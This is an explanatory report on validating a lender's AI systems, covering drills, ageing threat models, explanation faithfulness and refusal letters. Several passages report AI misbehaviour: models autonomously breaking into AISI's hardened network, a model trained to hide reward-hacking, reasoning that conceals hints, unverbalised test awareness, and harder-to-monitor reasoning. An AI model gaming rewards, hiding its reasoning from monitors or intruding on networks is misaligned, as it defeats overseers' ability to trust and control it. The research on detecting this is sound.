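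A system fails safely if a fault leaves it in a state that does little harm. The filter passed its drill, but only for a short interruption. At 4,000 applications a month, about 190 arrive each working day. If the clerks can read 80 payslips a day, the backlog grows by 110 a day, and after a week some applicants will have gone to another lender. The lender's report should state how long the manual arrangement can last.

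Organizations should measure detection separately, because victims often don't notice an attack. According to State of AI, two of the three organizations whose systems Claude entered in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had not noticed. An organization's claim that it has had no security incidents is therefore weak evidence unless the organization can show that it would have detected one.

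The lender's six-hour result applies to a large fault. If every income rises by 20%, the daily average jumps and someone will see it on a chart, but one applicant with a doctored payslip hardly changes the average. To learn whether staff would catch that, the risk team would have to add a few doctored payslips to the normal flow without telling anyone, then record how many staff catch and when.

Recovery time depends on when measurement starts. In the drill, recovery took a little over three hours from when staff noticed the fault, but more than nine from when the fault began. The longer figure matters more to applicants, about 150 of whom would have had a wrong income on file by the time the clerks took over.

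A drill can also reveal the limits of rollback, which means going back to an earlier version. The language model runs on the supplier's servers, so the lender can return to version 2.3 only while the supplier keeps it available. Rollback does not help if version 2.3 shares the weakness that the attack exploits. For the scoring model, staff also need a copy of the training data from before any poisoning, or the next training run will bring the problem back. Restoring the software does not correct past decisions, so the seven applications missing from the list are the most serious finding in the table.

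Drill results apply to the organization that held the drill. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that turned out very differently. So a supplier's excellent recovery time is no evidence about the lender's, even if both use the same software. A drill from two years ago may also have tested staff who have since left or configurations that have since changed.

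### How quickly a threat model ages

A threat model can become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because attackers get better. AISI provided an example on December 1, 2026, with a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modeled, with a reviewed security design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture.

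Each AI model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain an administrator's credentials in the research department. Nobody helped or gave it further instructions.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

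A technical fault unrelated to the attack stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

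A security report on Zero Energy that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker could have truthfully stated that every attack failed. The next generation of models succeeded in every completed attack against the same defenses.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking, and had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because the feature worked poorly in the simulation. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test's own design, too, rested on a false assumption about who could connect to what. But the network had no real users to trick and no forgotten old software, both of which help attackers in ordinary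 companies. The result does not show how often the models would succeed against a real business, but it does show that a clean result against one generation of attackers may be weak evidence about the next.

Testing on a single network also makes progress look more sudden than it was, because a run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on a range of tasks. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. These are still large gains between two generations, and an organization defending one network faces an all-or-nothing outcome like the one in AISI's test.

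Developers can keep safeguards on the models they offer to the public, which should delay criminals' access to these abilities. They can't do this reliably for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. The lender set its review date at four months, the lower end of that range. With an annual review, attackers could start using a new generation of models before the lender updated its threat model.

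*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. For the lender, that means revisiting its assumptions about attackers' skill and costs. In the lender's test, two human testers worked for five days and succeeded in seven of ten campaigns. The head of fraud should repeat the test with a current AI model among the attackers, and record which model it was.

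## How can an explanation be shown to match what the model did?

Nobody has a record of the true reasons for a credit score, so the lender can't check an explanation directly, as it can check a payslip reading against the payslip or see whether an attack got through. False reasons can also sound convincing. "Your debts are high for your income" is a sensible ground for refusing a loan, even if the scoring model ignored debts.

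An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. An explainability report is evidence of faithfulness only if it includes tests that an unfaithful explanation would probably fail. Suppose the lender's scoring model is a small neural network with 12 inputs. The report on it could contain these items:

| Item | What the lender's staff wrote |
|---|---|
| Subject | Single decisions by version 3.1 of the scoring model. Does not cover the model as a whole or the payslip reader |
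| Method and settings | Shapley values, calculated from all 4,096 combinations of the inputs. Baseline: a typical approved applicant |
| Audience and purpose | Loan officers who review refusals, and auditors. Applicants get a short letter based on the same values |
| Removal test | In 500 refusals, replacing the top-named input with other applicants' values raised the approval probability by 0.16 on average. Replacing a randomly chosen input raised it by 0.03 |
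| Randomization test | With random weights in the model, the top-named input stayed the same in 45 of 500 decisions, about what chance would give |
| Known-reasons test | For a hand-written rule that uses only debts and time in the job, the method gave all other inputs a value of zero in all 500 decisions |
| Stability | In two of five retrained models, income and the debt-to-income ratio swapped places in the overall ranking |
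| Known failures | The values do not predict what would happen if an applicant earned more. They cannot reveal that the income came from a misread payslip |

An explainability report has to specify whether it covers single decisions or the whole model, because income can be the most important input across all applicants but play no part in one person's refusal.

### NIST's four principles

For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

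- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

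A letter with invented reasons satisfies the first principle, and if it is well written it satisfies the second too, though checking whether applicants understand it requires tests with people. Only the third principle requires the explanation to be faithful. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can explain a wrong decision correctly. For example, if the lender's letter correctly gives an income of $245 a month as the reason for refusal, the applicant can see that the software misplaced a decimal point.

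Software for identifying birds illustrates the principle of knowledge limits. If someone uploads a picture of an apple, the software should report that it found no bird. If a bird is too blurred to identify, the software should report that it can't identify the bird instead of guessing. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on evaluating this principle, so an explainability report may have no established test to cite for it.

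The audience affects how much an explanation can leave out. A developer looking for a bug needs the internal steps, while a tornado warning works because it is short. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the required accuracy vary with the level of detail. They also warn that someone who collects many explanations may be able to work out how a system operates. In the lender's threat model, a competitor tries to copy the scoring model from its decisions, which is easier if every refusal comes with 12 numbers.

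### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, treats a model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the scoring model uses only income and debts, and that the lender converts its estimate of default risk into a probability of approval. An applicant earns $3,500 a month and owes $15,000. The baseline is a typical applicant, who earns $2,500 and owes $5,000. The staff run the model on every mixture of the two people:

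| Values taken from the applicant | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.70 |
| Debts | 0.40 |
| Income and debts | 0.45 |

The effect of each input depends on which one the staff change first, so the method averages over both orders:

- If income comes first, it adds 0.20 (from 0.50 to 0.70). Debts then take away 0.25 (from 0.70 to 0.45).
- If debts come first, they take away 0.10 (from 0.50 to 0.40). Income then adds 0.05 (from 0.40 to 0.45).
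- On average, income contributes (0.20 + 0.05) / 2 = +0.125, and debts contribute (−0.25 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.175.

The two contributions sum to −0.05, the difference between the applicant's 0.45 and the baseline's 0.50. But they do not show how the inputs interact. The higher income adds 0.20 for someone with low debts but only 0.05 for someone with high debts, yet its contribution is reported as a single figure of +0.125.

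With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest from the baseline. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, from 4,096 with 12 inputs to more than a billion with 30. For large models, software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, and the report should give the sample's size.

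### The choice of baseline

Now suppose the staff compare the same applicant with a typical approved applicant, who earns $4,500 and owes $5,000. The model gives the typical applicant an approval probability of 0.80. Changing only the income to match the first applicant's lowers the probability to 0.70, changing only the debts lowers it to 0.60, and changing both gives 0.45, as before.

| Baseline | Income | Debts | Sum |
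|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant (0.50) | +0.125 | −0.175 | −0.05 |
| Typical approved applicant (0.80) | −0.125 | −0.225 | −0.35 |

The applicant's income counts in their favor in one explanation and against them in the other, although neither the model nor the application has changed. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different baselines. An applicant who wants to know why they were refused probably cares more about the comparison with people who got a loan. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing income could choose the other baseline, so the report should name the baseline and justify the choice.

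### What the contributions do not predict

The applicant may also want to know whether a raise would help, but a positive contribution from income doesn't show that it would. Suppose the network has learned that people who report between $3,500 and $4,000 have often inflated their pay, so the approval probability dips in that range. A raise of $200 would then lower the applicant's chance of approval. Both explanations would stay the same, because neither calculation uses an income between $3,500 and $4,500.

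Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in a journal in 2024) that this problem applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives contributions that sum to the difference from the baseline. If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, a linear method gives each input the contribution it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

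The proof works because the contributions depend partly on the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be very different from the applicant. Changing the model's behavior only there can give an input any contribution without affecting how the model treats people similar to the applicant. Income can therefore have the same contribution in two models, even though a raise helps the applicant in one and hurts in the other. Someone who sees only the contribution can do no better than guess which model they have.

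The theorem covers the worst case in a rich class of models, which includes reasonably complex neural networks but not linear models. Trained networks might still mostly avoid that worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and both methods performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the example, such as measuring the slope, could do better on tables of data, but on images none did much better than chance.

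Two standard methods can therefore disagree about the same decision even if the software calculates both correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of very simple curves, SHAP and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

One recommended method is to test the model directly. If an applicant wants to know whether a raise would help, the lender's staff can submit 20 copies of the application with slightly different incomes and see how the approval probability changes. This takes a fraction of a second. But it doesn't show how much income contributed to the existing refusal, so Shapley values are still useful.

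### Tests of faithfulness

Phillips and colleagues describe several ways to test explanations. In a removal test, evaluators remove the inputs listed as important in the explanation and check whether the output changes more than when they remove others. For the applicant above, replacing their debts with the typical applicant's raises the approval probability from 0.45 to 0.70, while replacing their income with the typical applicant's lowers it to 0.40. Debts therefore have the larger effect, which is consistent with the Shapley values.

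Removing inputs can produce cases unlike anything the model has seen, and the output may change for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore retrain the model without the important inputs and measure how much worse it gets. But this tests a new model, which may get the same information from another input. For example, if the lender removes debts, the network can recover most of them from income and the debt-to-income ratio. The lender's removal test substitutes other applicants' values because using the original baseline would largely repeat the calculation the test is meant to check.

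In a randomization test, evaluators replace a model's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so its explanations should change. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers still highlighted almost the same parts of the picture. Those methods were mostly tracing the outlines of objects, which look the same whatever the model has learned. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing is weak evidence for it, because a method that always highlighted the least important input would also pass.

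Evaluators can also test an explanation method on a model whose true reasons they know. The lender's staff did this using a hand-written two-input rule, so they knew the correct explanation. This mainly checks the explanation software, since a trained network is far more complicated than such a rule.

Anthropic has tried a harder version with a language model. One group trained the model to exploit errors in the programs that score its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer would, did not. The exercise shows that investigators with enough access can discover a hidden objective, though one that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

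### Explanations that hide bias

All these tests assume that the developer is honest. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on tools such as LIME, which explains a decision by submitting slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the results. Many of these copies do not resemble real data. One might describe a 22-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. Slack and colleagues built software that recognizes such artificial inputs and applies a different rule to them.

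A dishonest lender could refuse real applicants because of their neighborhood but apply a harmless rule to everything the explanation tool submits, so the tool would never encounter the discrimination. In a related method called fairwashing, the developer publishes simple models that imitate the real one reasonably closely but treat people more fairly than it does.

An auditor can avoid the first trick by using real applications. If the lender approves 60% of applicants in one neighborhood and 40% of very similar applicants in another, the auditor should investigate an explanation that never mentions neighborhood. The auditor should also run the explanation tool on the software that makes the actual decisions, because a developer could supply a copy altered to look less biased.

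### Explanations that change with retraining

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still depend partly on chance, because training involves some randomness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If the lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, SHAP may rank income first in about half the versions and the ratio first in the rest.

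Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking method can avoid this. Suppose two models are equally good, but one relies more on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about at least one of them. The only way to keep the ranking stable without error is to declare a tie, which leaves it incomplete. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings, partly because the researchers used different test data in each run. When they kept the test data fixed in one experiment, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

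Their test for instability needs at least five retrained models. Suppose income's overall importance in the lender's five models is on average 0.02 higher than the ratio's, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.05. Dividing 0.02 by 0.05/√5 gives 0.89. That is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the lender should not claim that income matters more. The order would probably reverse in about one retraining out of three.

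Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the explanations of 25 or more models, which reduced reversals to under 1%. The average gives a stable account of what the data support, but it does not explain the applicant's decision, which came from one model. If that model relied on income, a letter that describes income and the ratio as interchangeable is not faithful to it. The lender could use all 25 models to make its decisions. Otherwise, it should explain the model it used and disclose that retraining might change the order of the reasons.

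### Using a model that people can read

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to be its own explanation. For example, it could give every applicant 50 points, add one for each $100 of monthly income, subtract two for each $1,000 of debt, and approve anyone with at least 60. The applicant who earns $3,500 a month and owes $15,000 gets 55 points. They can check the sum themselves and see that they would be approved if they earned $500 more a month or owed $2,500 less. Nobody has to test whether this explanation is faithful, because the lender used the same sum to make the decision.

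Phillips and colleagues summarize the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models. Rudin argues that organizations should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is equally accurate. Other researchers expect readable models to be less accurate, but Rudin replies that in many cases they are not.

The lender can settle this for its own data by training both kinds of model on the same loans and comparing them on loans kept out of training. If the network isn't clearly better, it is hard to justify. If it prevents many defaults, the lender has to weigh that benefit against having an explanation that is harder to verify.

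Readable models have limits too. A decision tree with 5,000 branches is too large for a person to follow in practice. Retraining a readable model can also change the reasons for its decisions, sometimes more drastically than retraining a neural network does. Caraker and colleagues point out that Lasso, a form of regression that drops unneeded inputs, may keep one of two correlated inputs and ignore the other completely. No short list of rules can extract the text from a photograph of a crumpled payslip, so the lender would still need an opaque model for that.

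### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an explanation of the answer, and researchers have tested whether it is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

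*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 experiment by Anthropic. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In a related test, models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score, but they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The kind of hint made a large difference:

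| Hint | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

A user who reads only the final answer may see even less than this. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and in none of the answers.

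Young's rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the scoring was more lenient. Scoring alone made a large difference in Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the methods differed by more than 30 percentage points. A report that gives a faithfulness rate should therefore explain what counted as acknowledging the hint.

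Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model answers "yes" to two contradictory questions and constructs a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence, particularly when it is incriminating. If a model writes that it is copying the answer from a leaked key, an evaluator has good reason to take that seriously. The lack of any mention of a key is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use one. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it does not exactly match the model's internal process.

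The lender can test the payslip reader's explanation by changing the input. Suppose the explanation is that the net pay came from the bottom line. Staff can change the number on that line and submit the payslip again. If the reading stays the same, the explanation was false. Researchers have run similar tests by cutting a model's chain of thought short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer doesn't change, the model was not relying on that part of the text. Young notes that the result varied considerably from task to task in Claude models.

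For the letters to applicants, the lender should not ask a language model why the scoring model refused someone, because the language model would produce plausible reasons without access to the real ones. The language model could safely put the Shapley values into sentences, as long as an ordinary program checks that each letter names the right inputs.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode what it is computing. If people could read the activations, they would not have to rely on what the model writes.

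*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool Anthropic built for this. One language model turns an activation into a text description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. A good reconstruction means the description contains a lot of information about the activation.

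Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not write this down. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed them.

The training rewards close reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. A description could include a false detail that doesn't affect the second model's reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and these agents did better than agents without it. Both results support using the descriptions as leads to investigate, but they don't establish that any single description is true.

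Tools like this are becoming more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but announced on December 3, 2026 that it was concentrating on work that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its production monitors, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary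 line of defense. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on December 2, 2026, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as still poorly understood.

The lender cannot run such a tool itself because it can access the language model only through the supplier's servers. If the supplier offers findings from one, the lender should ask whether the supplier tested the tool on models whose true reasons were already known, how often the tool was wrong, and whether another method confirmed the findings.

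## How can it be shown that people understand and can use an explanation?

The lender's Shapley values did well in tests of faithfulness, but an applicant who received all 12 in a letter would probably not know what to do with them. The lender has to explain its decisions to three kinds of reader, and a faithful explanation can be unhelpful to each of them.

| Reader | What they must be able to do | How a faithful explanation can fail them |
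|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Contest the decision | The letter names income as a reason but leaves out the figure, so the applicant can't see that the software read $3,500 as $350 |
| Loan officer | Catch an error before the decision takes effect | Checking 12 values takes longer than accepting the recommendation |
| Auditor | Trace the cause of a wrong decision | The values describe the scoring model, but the mistake was in the payslip reader |

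### Tests with readers

In a prediction test, staff show people some applications with the model's decisions and explanations, then ask them to predict its decisions on new applications. A second group does the same without the explanations. If the first group predicts better, it learned something about the model from the explanations. The report should also give the score for simple guessing. If the model approves 70% of applications, someone who always answers "approve" is right 70% of the time.

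In an error test, staff plant known mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, and count how many the readers notice. They also count false alarms, because a reader who questions everything will catch every error without distinguishing errors from correct statements. To test the auditor, staff can put back a fault they have already fixed, hand over the records of one affected application, and time how long the auditor takes to find the faulty component.

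The most direct test compares decisions made with and without the explanation. Suppose 40 loan officers each decide the same 50 past applications. Staff have altered the pay figure in ten of them so that the software recommends the wrong decision. Half the officers see only the recommendation, and half also see the explanation.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
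| Followed a correct recommendation | 85% | 95% |
| Followed a wrong recommendation | 40% | 60% |
| Right decisions overall | 80% | 84% |

With explanations, the officers made more right decisions, but only because they agreed with the software more often. They caught 40% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 60% without explanations. Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong.

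The overall score also depends on how many errors the staff planted. If 4% of recommendations were wrong instead of 20%, officers with explanations would be right 92.8% of the time. The software alone would be right 96% of the time, so the officers' review would make the decisions worse. A report should therefore give the first two rows of the table as well as the third. It should also treat this as a trial with 20 people in each group, not 1,000 independent decisions.

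### What experiments have found

An explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Those who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

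Explanations can also reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations helped when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze alone. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The lender could apply this by showing officers the relevant line of the payslip next to the figure the software read, so they can compare the two in seconds.

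More recent work suggests that a friendlier format does not prevent overreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational system that people could question. The conversational version gave people a better understanding of the AI system and more trust in it, but users of both versions relied on the AI system too much. Conversations powered by a language model made the overreliance worse.

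Explanations may have little effect on average. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. An average over many tasks and kinds of explanation can hide both helpful and harmful explanations, so the lender still needs its own trial.

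### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

Asking people whether an explanation was clear is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they see its suggestion. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

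Applicants' ratings also partly reflect the loan decision, because people who got a loan will tend to like the letter more than people who didn't. Ratings can still show that a letter is confusing or rude, but not that anyone could use it to find a mistake.

### What EU law asks an explanation to do

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

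Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025), the court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right is mainly meant to let them give their view and contest the decision. Sending them a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

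The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data, which is often called a counterfactual explanation. In *Right to explanation*, legal scholar Tristan Radtke cautions that this suggestion has to be read in the context of the case, but he expects such explanations to be useful in other cases too.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could check the explanation. The EU judges did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An applicant may therefore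 get a short explanation while an official checks it against confidential records.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

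Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Radtke thinks the ruling reduces the need for Article 86, but that the article could still matter for explaining the system's role, including how several AI systems interact. In the lender's case, that would mean telling applicants that one model read the payslip and another calculated the score.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should let people recognize breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. Article 86 of the Act does not list such details, and BEUC is asking for official guidelines that would.

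It is unclear whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the amendment adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) did not change Article 86. But Article 86 depends on the classification of credit scoring as high-risk, which takes effect only in December 2027, and the grace period for existing systems applies to Article 86 too. The GDPR right is not delayed in this way.

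### What US law asks

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. These must be the principal reasons and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful, but it does not require lenders to tell applicants what would have changed the result.

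The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, published two circulars on how the rule applied to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms so complex that lenders could not identify the reasons for a refusal. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample forms unless those reasons were specific and accurate.

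The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal may not be final. The withdrawal left the statute and Regulation B in place. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices. The most important one ends liability under the rule for practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. A lender should therefore assume that it still has to give specific and accurate reasons, though it has less official guidance on doing so with AI.

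### Testing a reason letter

Take the applicant from the Shapley example, who earns $3,500 a month and owes $15,000. The reason generator drafts this letter:

> We have refused your application for a loan of $6,000. An automated system assessed your application. The main reasons were that your debts are too high and your income is too low.

| Duty | Does the letter meet it? |
|---|---|
| US: specific, principal reasons that match the factors scored | Probably, if debts and income really counted most against the applicant. Nobody can tell this from the letter alone |
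| GDPR: which data the lender used, and how | No. It leaves out the figures, the payslip and the other inputs |
| GDPR: enough to contest the decision | No. If the software had read the income as $350, the letter would be the same |
| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Partly. It mentions an automated system but not what the system did or whether a person reviewed the result |

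To improve the letter, the lender's staff resubmit the application with smaller debts until the decision changes. They have to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio each time, because it is a separate input and the old value would describe an impossible applicant. The result changes at $9,000. The new letter reads:

> We have refused your application for a loan of $6,000. Our software read your monthly net pay from your payslip as $3,500. It then calculated a credit score from your pay, your debts of $15,000 and the details listed on the next page. A loan officer reviewed the result and agreed with it. Your debts counted most against you, followed by your income. If you had owed $9,000 or less and nothing else had been different, we would have approved the loan. We cannot promise the same result for a future application. If any of these figures is wrong, or you disagree with the decision,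 you can reply to this letter and another loan officer will look at your application again.

This version addresses all four rows only if its statements are true. An auditor can compare the reasons with the stored Shapley values and rerun the model at $9,000. The sentence about the loan officer also needs evidence, because if officers accept almost every recommendation within a few seconds, the review is a formality and a court might treat the decision as fully automated.

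The lender still has to find out whether people can use the letter. Suppose its staff give 200 volunteers an invented applicant's payslip showing $3,500 and a refusal letter based on a misread income of $350. Half get the old letter and half get the new one, which gives the income as $350. The staff ask the volunteers whether they would contest the decision and why. Of the 100 with the old letter, 12 suspect that the income is wrong, compared with 71 of the 100 with the new one. The difference is 59 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48 to 70.

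This is good evidence that the new letter makes a misread income easier to catch. The staff would need to repeat the trial with a correct figure to count false alarms. The 71% may not hold for real applicants, who know their own pay better than a volunteer knows an invented person's, but may stop reading after the first sentence.

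## How are claims and evidence linked to the components of a system?

The lender now has a validation report, results from attacks and drills, an explainability report and a trial of its refusal letters. Suppose an auditor reads in the validation report that version 2.4 of the payslip reader got 96% of payslips right. The auditor doesn't know whether the lender is running version 2.4, whether staff have reworded the reader's instructions since the test, or whether someone has edited the report. File names and version numbers can't settle this, because people mistype and reuse them. The lender needs a list of its components with an exact identifier for each, and a link from each claim to the component it describes and the evidence that supports it.

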